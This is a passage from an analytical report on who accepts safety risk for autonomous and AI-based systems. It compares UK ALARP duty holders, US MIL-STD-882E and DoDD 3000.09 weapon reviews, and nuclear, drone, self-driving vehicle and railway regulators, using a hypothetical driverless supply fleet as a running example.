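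The supply fleet could meet the safety criteria but fail an ethical assessment. Suppose one of the fifty workers uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses wheelchair users ten times as often as other people. That worker's yearly chance of death would be about 4 in 10,000 instead of 4 in 100,000. A duty holder might find this tolerable because it is below HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000, but an ethical assessment should identify it as serious discrimination. A detector that missed everyone equally often would not discriminate in this way, but it could still be too dangerous to use.

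The two kinds of approval overlap when one organisation hands an AI system to another. Under JSP 936, the receiving organisation's senior officer must "understand and accept the risk of using the product". This is better read as ethical risk than as risk to life, because accepting risk to life is the duty holder's job and the Ministry of Defence leaves existing governance roles in place. Even so, the officer and the duty holder might each assume that the other has examined the training images.

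Ethical approval from a minister could also put pressure on a site commander who has doubts about safety. The commander's duties would not change, because the minister's approval would not cover safety.

### Progress by October 2025

By October 2025, seventeen defence organisations had nominated a senior officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The Ministry of Defence nevertheless said its adoption of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". In their statements, all the officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge. Work to turn the policy into practical guidance for particular uses was also unfinished.

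The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This is hard to reconcile with the shortage of experts, because an organisation can appoint an officer and hold regular meetings without having anyone who can judge a detector's training data. The report also relies on the organisations' own statements, so it has the same weakness that the Defence Safety Authority found in internal assurance generally.

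### The 2026 review and the case for speed

The Ministry of Defence invited evidence from 20 February to 13 March for its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026). The review covered safety and operational rules from development to deployment, and the Ministry wanted a system "as permissive and simple as possible". The summary page, *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026), refers to innovation at "wartime pace".

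The ministry acknowledged the importance of safety, but it mostly asked about burdens, barriers and faster delivery. It did not ask for examples of rules that had prevented accidents. Respondents could volunteer them, but the evidence was always likely to favour relaxing the rules.

Industry has grounds to complain about regulation. *UK regs undermine rearmament, say Brave1 business leaders* (Hill, 2026) reports that companies in Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, complained that British regulations were holding back rearmament. In the UK Defence Journal's *Britain to buy thousands of drones and vows faster rollout*, the Labour MP Fred Thomas blames slow progress on rules split between several departments and regulators. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that in September officials were still deciding how to regulate and classify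 uncrewed vessels.

Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose drivers on a dangerous supply route suffer 0.5 deaths a year, and driverless vehicles would cause 0.1. A six-month delay then adds 0.2 expected deaths. At the depot, where the old lorries caused 0.004 deaths a year and the new fleet would cause 0.002, the same delay adds only 0.001. Avoiding the delay therefore prevents 200 times as many expected deaths on the supply route, but only if the estimate of 0.1 is right. If the vehicles would really cause one death a year, introducing them six months early adds 0.25 expected deaths.

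### The case for caution

Commodore Neil Mathieson, head of regulation and certification at the military air regulator, disputes the idea that the regulator is an obstacle, and told a conference in October that it had always found "a route to yes". *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator* (Allison, 2026) also quotes him as saying that only one of about 180 uncrewed systems in the UK inventory has a certificate. Most are below the threshold of size, speed, complexity and task that requires certification. *Drone Regulations* (Dransfield) explains that the regulator moved away from crewed-aircraft rules early on because an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to be hurt.

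A route to approval can still be slow and expensive, so this does not fully answer the companies. But the lighter rules depend on the danger to other people also being low. Mathieson expects that large drones sharing airspace with airliners may have to meet the same standards as crewed aircraft. The supply vehicles have nobody aboard either, so nearly all of their risk falls on people nearby. The Defence Safety Authority found that rushed purchases had brought non-compliant equipment into service, which is another reason for care.

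### New powers and the review of ALARP

Since the review opened, the government has mainly announced new powers and new bodies. In July, the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the Regulating for Growth Bill would greatly help defence to test autonomous systems, the UK Defence Journal reported. The Bill would allow regulatory sandboxes, which are trials under temporarily altered rules. The UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) says that a new Uncrewed Systems Centre aims to establish a regulatory pathway for defence innovation. HSE will publish guidance on how health and safety law applies to autonomous systems.

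The October Budget added a drone regulation unit led by the Ministry of Defence. Browning (2026) reports in *Defence takes focus in UK Budget’s £400m drone commitment* that the government had not yet explained how the unit would work or which regulations might change. Successful trials could lead to permanent rule changes but, as with interim accreditation, a short trial without accidents should not be enough to justify them.

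A separate review could affect duty holders more directly. The UK Government says the ministry is engaging with work on how defence applies ALARP. If this led the ministry to require a safety measure only when its benefit at least equalled its cost, defence policy would no longer require the extra sensors for the four yard vehicles, which cost about 2.5 times the value of the safety they add. The employer's duty under the 1974 Act might still require them. A duty holder who followed only the new policy could still sign off the fleet as "tolerable and ALARP" without the sensors, even though it would be more dangerous.

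## Risk acceptance in United States defence

The US armed forces already accept risks without an ALARP test. Engineers score each hazard, and the score determines how senior the official who accepts its risk must be. The method comes from the military standard MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The department amended the standard in September 2023, and a standards index still listed the amended version, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) or "Change 1", as current in June 2026.

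Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E added the risk of civilian harm to the aims in the standard's foreword. A fuller revision has been slow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. The group also considered adopting a civilian standard instead. But Hales (2023) lists a formal risk acceptance requirement among the features that any replacement must have, so a civilian standard would probably still require signatures.

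### Severity, probability and the matrix

Assessors start with the worst harm that the hazard could credibly cause. Environmental damage counts too, but the main categories are these:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
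| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

They then estimate how likely that harm is over the life of one item, such as a vehicle. Conference slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduce the matrix that combines the two. The numerical ranges below are examples from an appendix to the standard.

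| Probability over one item's life | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some time | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
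| Remote: unlikely but possible | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never happen | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed. A hazard that could kill a member of the public can never be rated a low risk, as in British military aviation. The American matrix applies the same rule to hazards that could kill a worker.

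### Who accepts each level

The standard leaves the choice of signatory to the department's acquisition instructions. Long-standing policy there assigns the levels as follows:

| Risk | Who accepts it | Must the user's representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a whole service (in the Army, an assistant secretary) | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
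| Medium or low | The programme manager | No |

The user's representative normally comes from the command that will operate the equipment, and must be of similar standing to the official who accepts the risk, so that a programme cannot ask a junior officer to agree with an assistant secretary. The representative takes part at every risk level, but must formally concur only for serious and high risks.

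Some of these posts are changing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who might take over some of the decisions. Local rules also vary. At one U.S. Air Force test centre, the commander can accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the centre, which notifies two higher safety offices within five working days.

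Somebody must accept a risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. According to NDIA, the department adopted this rule in March 2007, and 882E then dropped the older term "residual mishap risk". The standard instead uses "event risk", the risk from a particular configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as a trial or the start of service. A programme may therefore need several acceptances for one hazard. If the supply fleet were American, an official would have to accept the risk of the first yard trial with real mechanics, and retraining the detector would create a new configuration that could require another acceptance.

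The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition adopts the conferring reading of sign-off, in which the authority's signature makes a risk acceptable. That causes less trouble than it would in Britain because the standard defines "safety" separately, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, and a signature cannot make a system safe in that sense.

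### One hazard, three possible signatories

Suppose a supply vehicle fails to detect a person and kills them. The severity is catastrophic. The fleet of twenty has an expected toll of 0.002 deaths a year, and each vehicle lasts 15 years:

- Deaths per vehicle each year: 0.002 ÷ 20 = 0.0001
- Deaths per vehicle over its life: 0.0001 × 15 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670

This probability is occasional under the example ranges, so the risk is high and an assistant secretary must accept it. If the engineers halve their estimate of the detector's failure rate, the probability falls to 0.00075. The hazard is then remote and the risk serious, so a programme executive officer can accept it. The extra sensor considered earlier would also reduce the risk to serious, by cutting the probability to 0.000375.

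An assessor who used the verbal descriptions could get a different answer. Few people would describe a chance of 1 in 670 as "likely to occur at some time". For a whole fleet, the standard describes "improbable" as unlikely to occur, but possible, which fits twenty vehicles with 0.03 expected deaths in 15 years. The risk would then be medium, so the programme manager could accept it and the user's representative would not have to concur.

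The same danger to the mechanics could therefore go to any of three officials, depending on the scale used. The programme needs to choose its scale before anyone estimates the risk, just as a British duty holder needs to settle the threshold early. Otherwise, a manager who wants to avoid going to an assistant secretary can look for a scale that doesn't require it.

### Software ranked by its control over the hazard

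The standard states that engineers can seldom estimate the probability of a software failure from past data. Its mandatory software section therefore requires an assessment of how much control the software has over the hazard.

| Control category | What the software does | Supply-vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no planned way for anything else to detect an error and step in | A detector with no backup |
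| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | A detector backed by a laser scanner |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with independent backups | Software that requests a restart, which an operator must confirm |
| Influential | Gives information that an operator uses in decisions | A map of busy crossings |
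| No safety impact | Has no role in the hazard | A count of delivered pallets |

"Autonomous" here has nothing to do with intelligence. A simple timer that releases a brake would qualify if nothing could stop it.

Engineers combine the category with the severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much safety work the software needs. At index 1 they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they don't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

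For a hazard that could kill, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get index 1. Adding the laser scanner would therefore not reduce the work required on the detector, although it might greatly reduce the risk. This seems right, because the scanner's value depends so much on its independence. If the worst outcome were a permanent partial disability, adding the scanner would move the detector from index 1 to index 2.

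If a programme does not complete the index 1 tasks, the software's contribution counts as a high risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or seek acceptance at the top level. Requiring a more senior decision when evidence is missing is a good rule for any system whose failure rate is unknown.

The required tasks suit a learned detector less well. Engineers could analyse every line of its code and still not learn that it misses kneeling mechanics, because that fault comes from its training. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) traces the software section to a 2010 handbook and NATO guidance on munitions, both of which predate most of today's machine learning. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, argues that the aims of certification have not changed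 but that its methods must now account for AI and continuous software updates. The department has also issued a guide to safety principles for unmanned systems that covers AI.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires further approval for autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets by themselves once switched on, even if an operator can override them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

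| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the system, training and doctrine allow this |
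| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safety measures are in place, and so is a way to monitor changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the system in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

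The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the supply vehicles would not need this review. A vehicle carrying a gun that picked its own targets would need it. If a guard in a control room selected each target, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt. The directive also exempts some supervised systems, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles. All of these systems would still need risk acceptance under 882E, because the senior review is in addition to other approvals.

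An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This rule is useful for learned systems, but someone has to decide whether a retrained model differs "substantially" from the old one. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review for urgent military need.

The directive's requirement to show that failures have been minimised is less strict than it sounds. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing. The definition is sensible in that respect, but it sets no acceptable level and does not require considering whether a further precaution would be cheap. The under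 secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Outsiders also cannot tell how demanding the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. After the 2023 update, officials would not discuss which weapons they had reviewed or would review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy about weapons is reasonable, but without even a count of approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot judge whether an approval is informative.

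### The 2026 order to revise the directive

The department did not revise the directive in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the latest update. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11), the president ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new text appears to have become public, so the 2023 edition is the latest that outsiders can examine.

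Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, concerned that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank, welcomes regular updates and proposes that the definition cover software that assigns targets to many weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. This would close a gap, because reviewing each drone could miss an error in the program that directs them all. The researchers also urge faster experimentation, arguing that indefinite caution has drawbacks when Russia is learning from use in combat.

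Whether projects follow a new text may matter more than the text itself. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines.

### The buyer's signature and the operator's

In the United States, officials in the organisation that buys the equipment accept the risk, and the user concurs. In Britain, the duty holder usually commands the activity, and the procurement team supplies evidence. An American programme manager can pay for a better detector but has a delivery date to meet, while a British site commander sees the mechanics every day but may have no money for a fence.

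Both countries use scores to decide who owns a risk, but they can score the same risk very differently. The supply fleet's risk of killing a worker is low on the British aviation grid but high by the American example ranges. This is partly because the British grid counts events across the whole activity, while the American figures cover one vehicle's life.

The larger difference is that a British owner must show that the risk is both tolerable and ALARP, whatever its score. US law has no general duty equivalent to ALARP, and 882E aims for the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. An American programme could therefore cite its budget as a reason not to fit sensors to the four yard vehicles, if the right official accepted the risk, whereas in Britain the site would have to fit them.

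The American scheme creates some pressure to reduce risk, because a programme manager may prefer adding a cheap safeguard to asking an assistant secretary to accept the risk. But this pressure exists only when the safeguard would move the risk to a lower level. A vehicle with a 1 in 1,300 chance of killing someone over its lifetime has the same score as one with a 1 in 500,000 chance, so a safeguard that reduced the first risk to the second would not change who signs. Anyone making an ALARP argument would still have to consider that safeguard.

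The matrix also has no level of risk that an official must refuse. British policy has exceptions, but its default is that an intolerable activity should stop. The American approach is more candid in one respect, because an official who accepts a high risk signs for it as a high risk and has no reason to call it tolerable.

### Those who accept the risk and those who bear it

Neither scheme requires sign-off from everyone at risk. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) compare defence standards with the methods used for automated cars and point out that the people affected by a defence system's risks may not be the people who make the decisions. Under 882E, the procuring authority accepts the remaining risk, even if the system will be located in the middle of a town.

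Their example is an air-defence battery that protects a civilian area. They separate three sources of harm:

- **Unintended harm from the system**, such as debris that falls on a house after a successful interception.
- **Intended harm to the attacker**, which military decisions and the law of armed conflict govern.
- **Harm from the external threat**, which the battery may reduce, although it may also become a target itself.

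Braun and colleagues propose weighing these together and comparing the result with what would happen if nobody deployed the battery. This is fairer than counting only accidents, because leaving the battery in storage also carries risk. They concede that the external threat is extremely hard to calculate.

Whether the battery is worth having depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the battery causes 0.01 accidental deaths a year, an attack would kill twenty people, and the battery would stop half of all attacks. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the battery prevents 0.1 deaths a year and is clearly worth having. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, it prevents 0.005 deaths a year and causes twice as many deaths as it prevents. The residents cannot check which figure is right, and the official who accepts the risk may be relying on secret intelligence.

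Braun and colleagues argue that this balance does not unfairly shift risk between groups, because it weighs benefit and collateral damage within the same scenario. This does not quite follow, because the people under the debris may live a mile from the government building the battery protects, and a single total would hide that one group bears the risk while another benefits. Their paper is conceptual and does not test how residents would judge such a trade-off.

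The user's representative could object on behalf of the soldiers who operate the battery, but nobody has that role for the residents. Change 1's reference to civilian harm gives officials a reason to consider the residents but doesn't give the residents a say in the decision. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) listed safeguards for civilians in countries that host American autonomous weapons, among other subjects, in its questions to Hegseth. British residents would not sign off on the risk either, but HSE's guideline limit for members of the public would give them a figure to hold the duty holder to.

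## Acceptance by an independent regulator

British duty holders and American acquisition officials belong to the organisation that creates the risk they accept. In some civilian fields, an outside body must also agree. In *Permissioning and licensing*, HSE calls this "permissioning" and applies it to work with significant hazard, risk or public concern, such as work where one chain of events could kill several people. The work can start or continue only after HSE has consented, issued a licence or accepted a safety case.

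HSE would be unlikely to require this for the supply fleet, which mostly endangers people one at a time. Four other fields do require outside approval, and each arranges it differently:

| Field | Who makes the safety case | What the regulator decides | Main criterion | Who answers for safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | The licensee | Whether to license the site, and whether certain activities may go ahead | Risks are tolerable and ALARP | The licensee |
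| Civil drones | The operator | Whether to authorise an operation, and within what limits | A risk assessment, with crewed flight as the benchmark | The operator, while the aircraft's owner pays for damage on the ground |
| Self-driving vehicles | The manufacturer | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | A careful and competent human driver | The company responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard |
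| Railways | Whoever proposes the change | Whether new trains or infrastructure may enter service | One of three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable | The proposer |

In each field, the regulator gives permission but does not take over the risk. An operator with permission must still decide whether it is safe to go ahead.

### Nuclear sites

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Great Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). A standard licence condition requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case that identifies the operating limits safety depends on. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the guidance for its inspectors, places the prime responsibility for nuclear safety on the licensee for the installation's whole life. The licensee cannot delegate this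 responsibility, and must keep ownership of the safety case with people in its own organisation who are directly responsible for safety.

The 36 standard conditions give ONR six "primary powers": specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. ONR can, for example, require a licensee to get its consent before starting a particular activity. It can later modify or withdraw an approval, direction or consent, according to its *Licence condition handbook*. This would be useful for a learned system, because ONR could consent to one version of the software and reconsider after the supplier retrained it.

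ONR also has numerical targets for the frequency of faults, radiation doses, and the risks to workers and others. Each target has two figures. The Basic Safety Level is the higher one, and ONR expects any new facility at least to meet it. Inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once a facility reaches the much lower Basic Safety Objective, but the licensee's duty to reduce risk to ALARP continues below that level.

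ONR (2026) proposes to call the targets "risk indicators" and to replace the objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". The new names would make it harder to mistake the figures for pass marks. The revision also responds to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which called for a review of the guidance on tolerable risk (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 18 September, and the final version is expected in December 2026 (Nuclear Industry Association, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, 2026).

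ONR tells its inspectors to sample a safety case in proportion to the risk, and allows them to concentrate on the hazard when the risk is uncertain. For a learned system, this means asking how much harm a failure could do before asking how often the system will fail.

### A safety case for a robot in a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, show what a safety case for an autonomous robot at a nuclear site might look like. Their hypothetical robot surveys a pond where spent nuclear fuel lies in more than ten metres of water, and it uses a learned image classifier to navigate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the nuclear site operator Sellafield Ltd commented on the safety case, but neither has approved it for use.

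Anderson and Dennis build the case in roughly these steps:

1. **Identify the hazards** of this robot doing this task in this pond. They include splashes from the propeller, a breakdown that leaves the robot irretrievable, and an explosion of hydrogen at the surface. The published case deals with collisions.
2. **Compare the options** for doing the job, to show that the chosen one reduces risk to ALARP. Anderson and Dennis assume that this study has already found an autonomous robot necessary.
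3. **Estimate the harm.** They put the radiation dose from a collision at under 2 millisieverts. The same precautions would be suitable up to 20, which they treat as within ONR's Basic Safety Level for workers on the site.
4. **Choose a safety function** that prevents the collision, and state how reliable it has to be.
5. **Support that claim in two ways**, with evidence of a good development process and with independent checks of the finished software on its actual hardware.

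The simpler of the two proposed safety functions is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. Engineers can predict the behaviour of a few switches very well, so they can make a strong claim about this guard. The robot still has to navigate reasonably well, because a guard that trips constantly will wear out or tempt the operators to disable it.

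The more ambitious function lets the robot steer away from obstacles. A conventional sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, works alongside the image classifier, and the robot takes avoiding action if either detects an obstacle. A set of written rules then determines the action. Software tools can check that the robot responds properly in every situation the rules allow for. In 2023 these tools were still academic software, and Anderson and Dennis knew of none that could also check the timing of the robot's actual code. They suggest a timer that stops the robot if it reacts too slowly.

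Neither function relies on the learned classifier. Anderson and Dennis judged it "not feasible" to make a safety claim about such a component, so the classifier can make the robot more cautious, but the safety case does not depend on it. This approach is strong where a simple guard is enough. A supply vehicle relying on whiskers would not stop in time. It has to detect people from a distance, which is harder without machine learning. The pond is also a constrained place with few people in it, and the published safety case has placeholders where a real one would have evidence.

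### Civil drones

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates civil flying in the UK. Low-risk drone flights in the "open" category need no prior approval. A drone that flies out of its pilot's sight, or without a pilot, needs either an operational authorisation in the "specific" category or certification. To get an authorisation, the operator assesses the risk of the planned operation, normally with a method the CAA introduced in April 2025. The CAA then sets limits and conditions case by case. An authorisation therefore covers a particular operation, much as a duty holder's signature covers a particular operating envelope.

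The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, published *Aviation Autonomy* on 20 May 2026. The paper examines who should be responsible when nobody is flying the aircraft. By law, a person who can intervene during the flight is the remote pilot, even if the drone normally flies itself, and the flight is autonomous only if nobody can intervene. The Law Commission would keep this distinction because it leaves no doubt about who is responsible.

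Under the definition, a pilot must be able to intervene, but need not be able to do so in time. Suppose the CAA allowed one person to watch twenty delivery drones and take over any of them. The Law Commission wants the law to state clearly that this person can be the pilot of all twenty. If two drones got into trouble at once, the pilot might be legally responsible for both but able to save only one. The Law Commission wants the CAA to decide case by case how many aircraft one pilot may control, so protection against this depends on the CAA choosing a sensible number.

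For autonomous flights, present rules tell the operator to allocate the pilot's duties to someone. The Law Commission doubts that this can work for duties such as avoiding a collision, since nobody can intervene to perform them. It recommends that the operator should instead have to use a drone that can do the following:

- keep to the limits and conditions of its authorisation
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and break off a flight that may endanger people, property or other aircraft
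- obey the restrictions in designated zones
- follow the operator's procedures
- stay away from emergencies unless the emergency services have given permission.

This would be an improvement, because an operator would need evidence about the drone and could no longer comply by naming someone as responsible for a duty that no human can carry out. But no aircraft can avoid "any risk" of collision, so the CAA would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

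The Law Commission's general benchmark is an equivalent level of safety, meaning that an autonomous aircraft should pose no greater risk to people, property or other aircraft than a crewed one doing the same kind of job. Operators would keep legal responsibility for pre-flight checks even if staff or software carried them out. The Law Commission considers autonomous passenger flights too uncertain for a formal recommendation on responsibility, but it thinks most of the pilot's responsibilities should pass to the operator. It does not expect the more advanced kinds of AI to be approved for use in aircraft for at least a decade, and leaves their certification for later. If the technology moves faster, applications could reach the CAA before the rules are ready.

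Approval does not remove liability for an accident. The owner of an aircraft, or a company that leases it long-term, is strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground, so it must pay even if it was not at fault. The Law Commission expects this rule to work for drones too, although a separate project is reviewing manufacturers' liability. The Commission's proposals are not yet law. The government's interim response was due within six months of their publication, and its full response is due within a year.

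### Self-driving vehicles

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, but Great Britain will require the government's approval under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle will need type approval, which covers its technical standards, and then authorisation to drive itself. To be authorised, it must pass the "self-driving test", which requires that its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally. The Act applies to roads and other public places, so the supply vehicles would not need authorisation unless their route left the fenced site.

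The Secretary of State for Transport will use a statement of safety principles when judging safety. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) is a consultation on a draft of that statement. The Act requires the principles to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads that are safer than they would be without those vehicles. Under the draft, vehicles must at least match careful and competent drivers. The government considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

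In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it too low, and others doubted that vehicles could meet it. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would depart from a planned United Nations regulation and delay safer vehicles. That regulation, which could come into force in early 2027, would also require the manufacturer to have a structured safety case.

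The draft has ten principles, and most describe behaviour. A vehicle should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and recognise its own limits. The government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, collision records are incomplete, and no one can know at the time of authorisation how many collisions a vehicle will have on the road.

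These are good reasons to judge behaviour, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety for a learned system than for a person. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be about as safe as such drivers. That follows for people, because someone who anticipates hazards well in an hour's test probably does so all year, but a learned system might drive perfectly for the examiner and then fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the Secretary of State to monitor the fleet and publish a report every year.

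After authorisation, a regulated company must ensure that the vehicle still satisfies the test. A licensed operator will generally be responsible for problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board. None of this is fully in operation yet. The consultation closed on 9 September, and *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), from the law firm CMS, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation. The government still has to consult on the details of the process.

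### Railways

Mainline railways have a more developed method. *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from the railway safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), covers technical, operational and organisational changes. The company that wants the change, called the proposer, decides whether it is significant for safety. The proposer considers how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and whether anyone could monitor or reverse it. It must also count recent smaller changes, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting up a large change.

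If the change is significant, the proposer must show that each hazard is under control in at least one of three ways. The rules do not cover depot vehicles, but the supply fleet can serve as an example of how the rules work.

| Method | What the proposer must show | Example from the supply fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | A rule or standard that the industry widely accepts, or that the proposer can justify, controls this hazard | A recognised standard for brakes |
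| Reference system | A similar system has proved acceptably safe in use, would still win approval today, and works in similar conditions | The same vehicle at another depot with the same layout and lighting |
| Explicit risk estimation | An estimate of frequency and severity shows that the risk is low enough, which in the UK means as low as is reasonably practicable | The learned detector |

The proposer may choose any of the three, and can use different ones for different hazards. If it applies them correctly and puts suitable controls in place, ORR will not normally ask for more evidence that the residual risk is acceptable.

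The detector is the difficult case. It has no established code of practice. Another depot's fleet might serve as a reference system, but ORR warns that a record of safe service is unlikely to be enough for systems that must fail very rarely. The new system must also meet the same engineering requirements as the reference system. The remaining option is explicit estimation.

The rules set two design targets for failures of electronic systems. If a failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a rate of no more than one failure in a billion operating hours. For an accident that would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is one in 10 million hours. The supply fleet's estimated rate was one failure to stop per million hours, ten times the second target. To demonstrate that target with 95%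 confidence, the fleet would have to run for about 30 million hours without such a failure, which would take 750 years.

If a system misses the target, the proposer must keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements, but the system may still be acceptable. The targets are therefore less demanding than ALARP alone, which has no fixed point at which the proposer may stop looking.

The proposer remains responsible throughout, but an independent assessor checks its use of the method and the results. The proposer chooses the assessor, which can be a department of the same company if it has separate management and no part in the design. The assessor cannot question the proposer's decision about whether the change was significant. A proposer that disagrees with the assessor's report may go ahead if it records its reasons. The proposer then declares in writing that it has controlled every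 identified hazard to an acceptable level. If the change needs ORR's authorisation, ORR accepts this declaration unless it can demonstrate "a substantial safety risk".

These rules may change soon. RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, from the rail industry's safety body, refers to an updated regulation due in 2026. In May, ORR promised in *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026) to set out its expectations for AI by the end of September.

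### Comparing a new system with an old one

Equivalence to crewed flight, the careful and competent driver and the railway's reference system are all criteria that compare a new system with something familiar. Safety engineers also have more general criteria of this kind. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) lists several that other industries use and that developers of automated cars have considered.

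- **At least as good as the existing system.** Engineers call this GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*. The new system's overall risk must be no higher than that of the system it replaces.
- **Minimum endogenous mortality.** This starts from the natural death rate of the age group with the lowest rate, usually older children. A new technology must not add noticeably to it for anyone.
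- **Positive risk balance.** An automated system must do better than human drivers in a statistical comparison. Cieslik and colleagues trace its use for automated cars to the recommendations of a German ethics commission in 2017.

The criteria can give different results for the same system. The old lorries on the supply site caused 0.004 deaths a year and the new fleet would cause 0.002, so the fleet passes on GAMAB and has a positive risk balance. It fails on minimum endogenous mortality. In round figures, 20 in 100,000 of the safest age group die each year, and one technology may add up to a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Divided among the fifty workers, the new fleet's 0.002 deaths a year gives each an annual risk of 4 in 100,000, which is over the limit.

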